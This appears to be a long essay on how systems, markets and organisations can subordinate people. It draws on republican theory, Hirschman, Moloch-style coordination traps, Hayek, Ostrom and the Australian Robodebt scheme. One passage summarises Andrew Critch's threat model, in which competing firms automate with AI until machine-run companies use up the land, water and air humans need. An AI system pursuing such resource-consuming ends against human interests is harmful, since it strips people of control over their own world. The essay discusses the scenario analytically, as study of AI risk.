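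Pettit also reserves the most serious complaint for power over "basic liberties", the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, moving house and managing their own affairs. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This test gives sensible results for the drivers, because a company's power to add three minutes to a visit is hardly worth fearing, while the power to take away a woman's livelihood gives her good reason to keep quiet.

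Drivers would be better off if the parcel company published its rules and followed them exactly. A driver who knows that five departures cost her a shift can plan around this, which she couldn't do if her manager decided on a whim. Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, argued in his earlier work that power dominates people when effective, publicly known rules do not reliably constrain it. But he accepted that even racial segregation might cease to be domination, while remaining oppressive, if officials applied its rules strictly enough. Predictable treatment also doesn't give people a say in the rules.

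Pettit's article answers the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper wrong is "subordination", meaning ranking below another person. Kolodny holds that nobody can rank below a company, because people and companies do not belong on the same scale. The working definition of subordination, however, depends on control rather than rank, so a company can subordinate its drivers even if every manager treats them as equals.

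The example of the kindly master shows that this working definition is too narrow. It covers only systems that direct people, and a master who never gives an order directs nobody. The definition should also cover a system that could direct people at will in choices that matter to them, if they have no effective way to stop it or leave.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave, which he called "exit", or they can complain, protest or vote, which he called "voice". Economists had mostly studied exit, while political scientists had mostly studied voice, and Hirschman wanted to know how each affects the other.

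Hirschman started from the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. He suggested that this competition made the railway less likely to improve, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The railway could ignore their departure because the government covered its losses. So being able to leave easily can weaken an organisation's critics. But managers also listen more carefully to someone who could leave, and loyalty can keep people inside long enough for their complaints to have an effect.

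This fits the driver's situation at work well. If other firms are hiring, she can resign, and her manager knows it. If they are not, she may need a union. In the rebuilt city, she can leave only by giving up driving or moving away, so she has to rely mainly on her vote.

Exit and voice don't help someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. The driver on the sold route could delete the app in seconds, but she knows of no reason to. Switching apps wouldn't help her if every rival sold its routes too.

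Something can also be very hard to give up without subordinating the people who rely on it. A person with type 1 diabetes would die without insulin, but insulin does not subordinate her. A company that was her only supplier might, if it could set any price it liked or attach conditions to the sale. People who can't easily give something up are vulnerable to whoever controls it, so it matters who that is and what they can do.

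### Can a system with no ruler dominate anyone?

Sometimes nobody in particular controls the system people rely on. Suppose road signs fell down and nobody replaced them, map publishers closed as sales dropped, and thousands of drivers bought cars with the app built in, all without the city ever deciding to rebuild its roads around the app. A resident who cannot drive without the app would then have nobody in particular to blame.

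According to Pettit and Lovett, a person may suffer an injustice without being dominated, because domination requires some person or organised group to have power over her. They regard laws and customs as sources of the power that some people hold over others. For example, the institution of slavery gives the master his power, but the master is the one who dominates the slave.

Others think this misses part of what was wrong with slavery and with some kinds of paid work. In the nineteenth century, American labour republicans pointed out that a worker without land or tools could leave any particular employer but had to work for someone. No employer has power over her before she takes a job, so an employer's power can't explain why she is not free to refuse them all. Rafeeq Hasan's *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) concludes that institutions themselves dominate people, so that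 slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker.

The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke reaches a related view by asking whether a mugger dominates his victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the question with a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes, the robber has the power of life and death over the slaveholder. But local law and custom still treat the robber as property and the slaveholder as a citizen, so it would be very odd to call the robber the dominant one.

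A theory that allows domination without a ruler must avoid implying that everyone is dominated. The students in a lecture hall could drive out their professor if they all decided to, but they hardly dominate the professor. Pettit replies that people who might join together are different from an agent that can already act. Lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who may swim would dominate the people on their beach, because they already work as a team. A homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet faces something in between. The diners haven't agreed to act together, but each can count on the others and the staff to support throwing him out. Icardi argues in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* that Gädeke's account can also escape some of Kolodny's objections to Pettit, including the complaint that Pettit counts mere possibilities as domination.

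The argument matters most in the labour market. Lovett and Pettit have cited free exchange in a competitive market as a good example of life without domination, because a worker can leave an employer who tries to exploit her. The political theorist Robert Taylor would strengthen this protection with antitrust policy and grants of capital, so that workers could afford to quit or start their own firms.

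Competition works less well against a condition that every employer imposes. If all the parcel companies use the same software, a driver who moves from one to another will still work the same way. In *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, Bryan (2022) examines what would make an alternative reasonable for her. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had proposed that an alternative is unacceptable if it is both worse than what the person has and particularly bad. By this standard, a driver who could work in a decent bakery for slightly less money has an acceptable alternative, but one whose only other option is to go hungry does not. Bryan admits that the threshold is imprecise.

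Bryan also argues that acceptable alternatives are not enough, because even people who are nobody's employee can depend on others' permission to work at all. For instance, a self-employed courier may own her van and have savings, but every customer in town may order through one platform. Although she can refuse any particular delivery, she needs the platform's permission to run her business.

Whether to call this "domination" is partly a question about a word. The resident who cannot drive without the app has the same options whether a council planned it or nobody did, but the remedies differ. People can restrain a council or a company. If the problem grew out of many separate decisions, they will have to change the rules or build an alternative. Subordination does not need a ruler. On one reading of Marx, a market directs producers without anyone giving orders, because those who do not make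 what is most profitable go out of business. But an arrangement only subordinates people if people made it and could change it. Otherwise, bad weather would count as subordinating farmers.

### Can people consent to be absorbed?

If consent can justify a great deal of obedience, perhaps people could agree to become parts of a larger whole. John Stuart Mill thought there was a limit to what they could agree to. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery should be void. He reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up all future use of it. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that anyone be "free not to be free". Robert Nozick, by contrast, thought a free system would allow such a sale.

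Mill's argument is too broad if it condemns every lasting commitment, since a soldier and a monk both give up a good deal of future liberty. A soldier can go to prison for leaving his post and may have to obey an order that gets him killed. A Benedictine monk promises obedience for life and owns nothing.

Monks and soldiers do not give up all their freedom, or give it up all at once. The sixth-century *Rule of Saint Benedict* requires a newcomer to wait about a year, during which the monks read him the whole rule three times and remind him that he is free to leave. Catholic law now also requires at least three years of temporary vows before a member of a religious order can commit himself for life. A volunteer soldier normally signs up for a fixed term, and military law in many countries requires him to refuse an order to murder prisoners. A contract to become someone's slave would have no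 end date and no limit on what the master could demand.

An institution also has much more power over its members when an outside authority will force them to stay. In medieval England, the head of a religious house could obtain a royal writ for the arrest of a runaway monk. Today a monk may believe that God holds him to the same vow, but in most countries he can leave and the police won't bring him back.

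People can also use someone else's power to protect their own decisions. In an example of Pettit's that Hamilton repeats, an alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks the drinks cupboard. The drinker still controls the arrangement if the friend has promised to return the key at a day's notice, because the delay only stops him from acting on a sudden craving. But if the friend can keep the key indefinitely, the drinker is subordinate to the friend, even if the friend means well.

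Consent therefore seems able to justify a demanding way of life when people know what they are joining, can try it first, and keep some power to judge whether the others are honouring the terms. It does much less to justify an authority that has no other justification. Kirby reports that Raz gave consent only a marginal role, in which it might be enough to justify a regime that almost met his other conditions. Consent cannot justify authority over conscripts, or over children whose parents joined on their behalf.

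### Whether people could still do without it

A person can gradually lose the ability to leave a system while keeping every legal right to do so. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgement on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a habit of letting software replace one's own judgement and learning. A driver who follows a navigation app's bad directions into a field has overrelied on it once. If she uses the app for every trip, she may never learn her way around her own town.

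Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when navigating without it. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime. Heavier users did not report having started with a poor sense of direction, which suggests that the GPS use came before the poor memory, but 13 people are too few to establish this.

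Other findings are milder. Hedrih (2024) reports a meta-analysis in *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*. People who relied more on satellite navigation knew their surroundings slightly less well and had a slightly poorer sense of direction, but they were not significantly worse at finding their way. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, healthy older people who used GPS more often rated their own sense of direction lower but did not do worse on objective tests. They may have learned to navigate before the technology became common, so the result is weak evidence about children who have never read a map.

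Most drivers could probably recover the skill if they had to, but it would not help them in the rebuilt city, because there would be no signs to read. People's ability to do without a system depends on what others maintain as well as on what each person remembers.

### Five tests

Each of these accounts notices something that the others overlook. Together they suggest five questions to ask about any system on which people rely:

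1. Whose ends does it serve?
2. Can the people who rely on it understand what it does and contest it?
3. What would it cost them to leave?
4. Can they, or people acting together, reverse the arrangement?
5. Does the ability to do without it survive?

Reversing an arrangement changes it for everyone, while leaving it changes only the situation of the person who leaves. A driver who resigns from the parcel company does not change her colleagues' working conditions, but a vote to put the signs back could help even residents who cannot afford to move.

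| | Private trip | Sold route | App required by an employer | Rebuilt roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ends? | The driver's | Hers and the petrol chain's | Mainly the employer's, in return for pay | Hers and the city's |
| Can she understand and contest it? | She can ignore any turn | Not while the payment is secret | She understands it, but may need a union to contest it | Mainly by voting |
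| Cost of leaving | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, if she finds out | Her job | Driving, or her home in the city |
| Can people reverse it? | Easily | Yes, with a rule on disclosure | Yes, if the company agrees or has to | Slowly and at great expense |
| Does the ability survive? | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Hardly |

A system subordinates people when it serves, or could at any time begin to serve, ends they reject, and they have no effective way to contest it, change it or leave. The answers can't simply be added up, because almost every job serves someone else's ends and almost everyone would find it ruinous to give up electricity, and neither fact alone amounts to subordination. The sold route is mainly a deception, since a driver who learned about it could leave at once. The app at work subordinates the driver if she rejects the way it runs her day, nobody will listen to her, and she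 would go hungry if she quit, but not if she could move to the bakery next month.

The rebuilt roads are harder to judge, because the driver gets where she wants to go. If the company behind the app can change the routes as it likes, she is subordinate to it, at least when she drives, even if it treats her well. But if residents can make the company give honest directions and can replace it when it fails, she depends on the app much as she depends on the water supply.

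## How can a system that nobody commands work against its own members?

Residents who dislike how an app manages traffic on their roads can complain to a company or a council. But sometimes the people harmed by an arrangement are the ones who keep it going, even though they would all like it to end.

### Ten farms on a lake

"Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes a thousand fish farms that pollute the lake they share. To simplify the example, suppose there are only ten farms, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. A farm can run a filter for $300 a month or release its waste, which costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $60 a month in lost fish.

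| Farms without a filter | Earnings of each farm with a filter | Earnings of each farm without one | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $7,000 |
| 1 | $640 | $940 | $6,700 |
| 5 | $400 | $700 | $5,500 |
| 9 | $160 | $460 | $4,300 |
| 10 | – | $400 | $4,000 |

An owner who switches off her filter saves $300 and loses $60 to her own waste, so she gains $240 whatever the others do. The other nine lose $540 between them. If all ten switch off their filters for this reason, each ends up with $400 instead of $700. Game theorists call this a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

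The owners all want a clean lake, but one who runs her filter alone earns $160 while her neighbours earn $460. The lake can therefore become polluted even if no owner is malicious or stupid.

Alexander also imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this, but each obeys for fear of the others. A public announcement that everyone believed could end the shocks at once, because nobody would want to continue after the others had stopped. The farmers' problem is harder to solve, because even if they all promised to run their filters, each would still gain $240 a month by breaking the promise.

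### How the scrupulous disappear

Some owners will keep their filters on out of conscience, but competitors who don't may gradually replace them. Suppose companies that refuse to dump their waste make 90% of an industry's sales. Their sales stay level, while the rest dump their waste, invest the savings and grow by 10% a year. After 23 years the two groups are about the same size, and after 46 years the companies that dump waste have 90% of the sales, even though no manager has changed their mind and nobody has ordered anyone to pollute.

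Selection among firms is like the spread of selfish animals within a group, except that successful firms grow instead of having more offspring. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that such selection could work even if firms chose their methods at random, because those that happened to be profitable would survive. Putting kinder managers in charge would not help for long if their companies then lost business to less kind ones, though someone who saw only the end of the process might conclude that greedy people had taken over the industry.

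This happens faster when competition is fiercer, but selection among firms is often weak. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. If such inefficient plants can stay in business, a well-run company can probably survive the added costs of acting on some scruples.

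### Moloch and egregores

Alexander's essay turns these examples into a general argument. When people compete on one measure and can do better on it by giving up something else they value, those who do so get ahead, and the rest must copy them or drop out. In the end nobody is ahead and everyone has lost something they valued. For example, if some couples take a second job to outbid others for houses near good schools, the others must do the same. Prices then rise, and each family gets much the same house as before but has less time with its children.

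Alexander calls this pattern Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice whom the poet Allen Ginsberg used as an image of industrial civilisation. He thinks that imagining the system as an agent makes it more obvious that the system has no agency.

Alexander also asks why competition has not already destroyed everything people care about. Part of his answer is that there is still wealth to spare, and that employers can only push human bodies so far. Competition also often rewards serving people. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to please American coffee drinkers and attract local workers. But it could also profit from a pesticide that raised its yields and made the drinkers ill without their knowing why. Alexander fears that new technology will create many more opportunities to profit while harming people.

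The remaining protection is coordination. Alexander writes that people who came together into a superorganism could solve these problems easily, as a single gardener can manage a whole garden. He considers the argument that a monarch could be the gardener, since a monarch has nothing left to compete for, but concedes that the monarch might turn out to be a Stalin. Some of his readers objected that monarchs never stop competing, because they need generals and officials to keep them in power. This seems right, and it means that even a kind monarch would not end the competition.

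*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he assumes people are completely selfish, and that 95% selfishness might be enough to change the result. If this means that an owner values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, it won't save the lake. She would count her neighbours' $540 loss as only $27, against her own gain of $240. To change her decision, she would have to value their dollars at more than 44 cents. But a little kindness is enough to prevent acts that do more than 20 times as much harm to others as good to the person who commits them, which include many of the worst acts.

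People also escape some of these traps. Alexander gave science as an example of a trap, because no journal had a reason to be the first to accept studies before anyone knew their results. The journal *Cortex* began doing so in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer this option. Scientists who cared about reliable results gave credit to colleagues with higher standards, which reduced the disadvantage of going first.

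Writers on internet forums sometimes call Moloch an "egregore". The word comes from Western occultism, where it means a spirit that arises from a group's shared thoughts and feelings. They apply it to any collective, such as America or Microsoft, that seems to behave like a being in its own right, often at its members' expense.

The word is vivid, but it covers two very different things. Microsoft has a board, written plans and a settled way of making decisions, so it meets List's definition of an agent. A customer can sue it, and a government can negotiate with it. The ten farmers have no common plan, and the pollution continues because they cannot decide anything together. Someone who treats both groups as creatures with wills may look for someone to blame for the pollution, when the farmers need a rule to limit it.

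### Processes that continue whoever takes part

The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a similar argument without invoking a demon in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and she catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one of them to stay away.

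In Critch's main story, companies buy software that can do their managers' work. Those that hold back lose business, until highly automated companies trade mainly with each other and use up the farmland, water and air that people need. He retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because whenever one company slows down, a faster competitor takes its customers.

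Even if fully automated companies still served their shareholders, they could use up the air those shareholders breathe. Each company's shareholders would receive all the profit from its pollution and suffer only a small part of the damage, much like the fish farmers, who don't want a dirty lake either. The story also depends on governments failing, and Critch explains how they might. In one version, countries with strict rules loosen them because their economies are falling behind those of more permissive countries. He doesn't show that this is likely, and he says researchers still need to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

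Critch recommends that people try to give each company or AI system a strong preference against harming humanity, and that they change the conditions under which all of them compete. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him with the idea, would check whether a market has monopolies, unions and independent regulators before looking at any particular firm. Critch adds that some of these processes are good. For instance, firms competing to find better ways of regulating AI might protect people even if no single firm was essential to the process.

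### Is the world economy a superorganism?

In *Economics for the future* (2020), Nate Hagens, who studies energy and the economy, applies the idea to the world economy. He begins with starlings. Each bird follows a few simple rules about staying near its neighbours, and together they form patterns in the sky that no bird planned. He suggests that most people also follow simple rules. They cooperate to earn a financial surplus, do what their culture approves of, and spend the surplus on comfort and enjoyment.

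Hagens thinks the combined result is a mindless, energy-hungry superorganism. In 2018 it used energy at a constant rate of 17 trillion watts, more than 80% from fossil fuels. He estimates that a barrel of oil can replace about four and a half years of a labourer's work, which makes a year's supply of fossil fuel equivalent to some 500 billion workers. He thinks nobody is in charge of the superorganism, not even politicians or billionaires.

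Economists call much of what worries him an externality, an unpriced cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The $540 that a farm's waste costs its neighbours is one example, and the damage from carbon dioxide is another. The standard remedy is to charge whoever causes the cost.

Hagens's theory also tries to explain why governments don't impose the charge. Households, companies and states borrow expecting growth. He argues that growth requires more energy, so voters and politicians will resist anything that makes energy expensive. He predicts that people will not vote en masse to keep fossil fuels in the ground, and that the economy will not grow while low-carbon energy replaces them.

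The evidence is mixed. British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008, and later studies estimated that it cut the province's emissions by 5% to 15% with little effect on its economy. This suggests charging for the side effect works. But the tax became unpopular, and the province abolished it for consumers in 2025, much as Hagens would expect. On the other hand, about 59% of voters in Ecuador chose in 2023 to stop drilling for oil in part of the Yasuní national park, although the government has been slow to close the wells.

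Hagens also reports a 99% correlation between energy use and world output from 1965 to 2012. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two things that grow steadily for decades will be closely correlated. By his own figures, the energy used per dollar of output fell from 11 to 8 megajoules over the same period.

Hagens's claims about debt, energy and elections are worth testing, but they can all be made without the word "superorganism". The word can also mislead. Hagens says the economy has survival instincts that override those of the people in it, but there has been no selection among world economies to produce such instincts. He also says that the superorganism need not be humanity's destiny. This is easier to understand if the problem is a set of incentives rather than an organism, because people can change incentives by repealing a law or introducing a tax.

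### Hayek's case for having nobody in command

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that people were better off because nobody commanded the market. Much of the knowledge an economy needs, he wrote, is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Hayek thought no central board could collect all this in time to use it, and its statistics would have to lump together things that differ in important ways, such as location and quality.

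But the shipper and the manager also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. People who use tin begin to use less of it or look for substitutes, which raises the prices of the substitutes, and so on through the economy. Tens of thousands of people adjust what they do "without an order being issued", and hardly any of them need to know why the price of tin rose.

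People who use tin don't have to agree about what it is for. A dentist who uses it in fillings and a manufacturer who uses it in toy soldiers can both respond to the price while keeping their own purposes. A planner sharing out the tin would have to decide which purpose mattered more, and at least one of the two users would have to accept that decision. Hayek speculated that without prices people might have developed a very different civilisation, perhaps something like the "state" of the termites. He valued prices partly because they let people choose their own occupations and use their own knowledge.

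If a market works as Hayek describes, the lack of a commander protects people from serving someone else's plan, whereas a central planner would have to decide what everyone else should produce. His account is a strong reply to the assumption that a system without a ruler must be out of control.

Hayek accepted that this works only under certain conditions. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that prices can coordinate people only if producers must adapt to them and cannot control them. He acknowledged that factory smoke harms people who never agreed to it, and that competition does not adequately solve many problems of crowded towns. He even allowed that everyone might be better off if they all switched to electricity together, though no individual could bring that about. He would usually have given up such gains, because nobody can predict which of several competing methods will lead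 to something better.

In the lake example, the price of fish reflects how scarce fish are but leaves out the damage each farm does to its neighbours. If the farms had to pay more than $240 a month to release unfiltered waste, each owner would do better with a filter and could still run the rest of her business as she liked. Much of the apparent disagreement between Hayek and Alexander is therefore about how many important costs are missing from prices.

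Markets also give more weight to the purposes of people with more money. Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had almost as much food in the famine year of 1943 as in earlier years, but the price of rice rose far beyond what rural labourers earned. Some historians dispute his harvest figures. If he was right, merchants and buyers responded to prices without anyone giving orders, and labourers who were free to pursue their own ends could not afford to eat.

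### People who govern a resource themselves

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains by adding another animal. Many scholars concluded that either a government or a private owner had to take control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users of a fishery, forest or irrigation system had looked after it for generations under their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she set out eight principles that the lasting arrangements had in common.

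Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked these principles against 91 later studies. For each of the 77 separate cases they found in these studies, they recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles into two parts each. The totals below vary because many cases lacked information on some principles.

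| Ostrom's principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
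| 4a. Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and increase | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Small groups work within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

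Success was more common when a given principle was present. When the monitors were users or answered to them, 27 of the 28 cases succeeded. For example, in one forest in Nepal, each household helped pay the guards and villagers supervised them. In another, the local authorities paid the guards and villagers had no such role, and people were beginning to take too much timber. Monitoring can also take almost no effort. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water neighbouring fields in turn, so everyone can see who is taking water.

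These figures don't prove that the principles cause success, because a village with a healthy forest may find it easier to hold meetings and agree on rules. One study of 95 Indian forests found more guards where the forest was in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired them in response to the damage. Bias among researchers who admired Ostrom seems unlikely to explain the figures, since the 31 studies that never mentioned her principles supported them at least as strongly as the 60 that did.

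The cases are also mostly small and local, and Cox and colleagues remain unsure whether the principles apply on a larger scale. Several studies found that communities cooperated less as they became more connected to outside markets. Someone who can earn a living in town depends less on the village's irrigation channels and so has less reason to help maintain them. As with Hirschman's Nigerian railway, the ability to leave protects that person but may weaken the group that remains.

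Self-government can also serve some people at the expense of others. Fishing villages often protect their stocks by keeping outsiders away, and critics of Ostrom's approach point out that powerful local people can take over meetings meant to include everyone. Cox and colleagues recorded environmental success, which doesn't guarantee that a community treated its poorer members fairly.

### What would save the lake

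Ten owners who expect to be neighbours for years have a good chance of keeping their lake clean. They could agree that if one of them switches off her filter, the others will do the same from the following month. She would gain $240 in the first month, but after that she would earn $400 a month instead of $700. They could also fine offenders. If an inspector caught half of them each month, the fine would have to be more than $480 to make pollution unprofitable. Not everyone has to join. If only six owners run filters, each of the six earns $460, which is more than the $400 they would all earn with a dirty lake, although the four who stay out earn $760.

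Such an agreement is much harder to maintain among a thousand farms. The others may not notice when one owner cheats, and they are unlikely to ruin the whole lake to punish her. It is harder still if anyone can open a new farm without joining the agreement, because newcomers with lower costs can drive out the farms that keep to it. A government can solve both problems by making the rule apply to everyone, but it needs inspectors who answer to the public rather than to the largest farm.

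The owners' agreement may also do nothing for other people. If the waste flowed down a river to a town without harming the lake, the ten farms could cooperate and never buy a filter. They could also use their meetings to fix the price of fish. The townspeople and the customers would need a court, a regulator or a vote that could bind the owners.

A system without a commander is therefore likely to serve its members when those who cause harm have to bear it or pay for it, when the people affected can change the rules, and when rivals cannot profit by ignoring those rules. The tin market comes fairly close to meeting these conditions for the tin itself, because anyone who uses more tin has to pay for it. Carbon dioxide emissions do not meet them, because most of the people they harm live in other countries or have not been born, and a country that charges for emissions may lose factories to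 one that doesn't. Since January 2026, the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods to reduce what foreign producers gain from polluting without charge at home.

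## Who answers for a decision made by an organisation or a machine?

An inspector who finds farm waste in a lake can ask the farm's owner to explain it, and can fine her if the explanation is poor. The right person to ask is often harder to find in a large organisation. When a welfare office stops someone's payments, the clerk on the phone may not have made the decision, the manager who wrote the procedure may have moved to another job, and the letter may have come straight from a computer.

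Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The consequences can be informal. An ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's report can put pressure on a minister. Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. For the same reason, publishing data is not enough if nobody in particular has the job of questioning it.

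Accountability once meant that subjects answered to their rulers. Bovens mentions William I, who in 1085 required the landholders of England to render a count of what they possessed. Today people expect the authorities to account to them.

### How each stage can fail

It is hard to get an explanation for a decision when nobody can tell who did what. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", which results when a policy crosses many desks and officials follow practices whose inventors have left, then move on before their own ideas take effect.

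Questioning a decision fails when the only person available to question can't change it. The British writer Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, calls this an "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). A passenger whose flight is cancelled can shout at the gate attendant, but the attendant can't change the airline's policy, and the complaint never reaches the people who can. Davies also describes 440 squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's airport in 1999 without the right papers. A government department ordered the airline to destroy them, and the airline's staff put them through a shredder. Hardly anyone involved would have chosen this, but each could say they were following an instruction.

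Taking discretion away from clerks can be a good idea, because a clerk who cannot bend the rules cannot sell favours or punish people she dislikes. It becomes a problem when people have nobody else to complain to.

People may face no consequences for a harmful decision because none of them seems to deserve any. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. He called this a responsibility gap. List, who thinks some organisations are agents in their own right, points out that organisations can leave the same gap. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people, an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But the courts convicted nobody, because they looked for individuals to blame and the fault was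 spread across the firm.

Matthias concludes too quickly that people are blameless when they can't predict what a machine will do. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but she knows it might bite somebody. List also doubts that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer. A true responsibility gap exists only if everyone involved took proper care and the machine still did something we would have blamed a person for. Such cases are possible, but people can easily mistake an ordinary failure for one.

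### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they declared. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which explains how the scheme worked.

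People on benefits had to declare their earnings every fortnight, and employers told the tax office what they had paid each person over the year. The welfare department had long compared the two. When they differed widely, an officer would read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, make the employer supply pay records. The department reviewed about 20,000 cases a year this way.

Robodebt removed most of the officers. The software asked the person to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or only confirmed the annual figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period her employer had reported, which was often the whole tax year. For each fortnight in which the average was high enough to reduce her benefit, the department claimed it had overpaid her.

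The law did not allow this. The rule for youth allowance counts income "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received", as quoted in a later dispute, the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026). The purpose was to help people when they had little or no money coming in.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight in a shop from July to December, loses her job, and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight until the tax year ends in June. She declares everything correctly. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight.

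| Each fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $1,000 | $0 |
| Her averaged income | $500 | $500 |
| The benefit she received | None | $500 |
| The benefit due on her averaged income | – | $300 |

The annual income figure of $13,000 is accurate, but averaging moves half of it into months when she earned nothing. This makes it look as though she received $200 too much in each of 13 fortnights. The department would have demanded $2,600 that she did not owe, and could have added a 10% penalty of $260.

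People with irregular earnings were most exposed to this error. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that parliament had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. Those who did so were therefore more likely to receive a false debt. Students were also at risk, because the Australian academic year does not match the tax year.

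### Proving that you owe nothing

Recipients, who were among the poorest people in the country, had to disprove a debt without the department first having to show that it existed. Sometimes they needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

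The department's staff also made it hard to ask for help by deliberately leaving the compliance team's telephone number off the letters, so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 trials only about 40% of people made contact. Some had moved house, never saw the letter, and first heard of the debt from a debt collector. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. It did not explain in the notices how it had calculated the amount.

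Checking the cases properly would have used up much of the expected saving. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. If an officer had spent just one hour on each, it would have taken more than 500 full-time staff.

### How the warnings got lost

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By March the proposal for Cabinet said the plan needed no new legislation, and did not mention averaging.

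By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed them for the earlier advice, they handed it over but falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since it was written. In April he reported that the debts the system raised were accurate based on the information available, and for years ministers cited his report as proof that the system was lawful.

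People who appealed to a tribunal sometimes won, because its members held that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected their debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department that had asked for the advice left it as a draft. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the welfare department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping this would end the case. The government gave way that November, after the Solicitor-General had advised against averaging and a second person, Deanna Amato, had gone to court.

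Complaining helped some individuals without threatening the rule that had harmed them. An organisation that can settle quietly with its most persistent critics may never have to defend how it treats everyone else. Leaving the system offered no protection, because the department pursued people who had stopped claiming years before.

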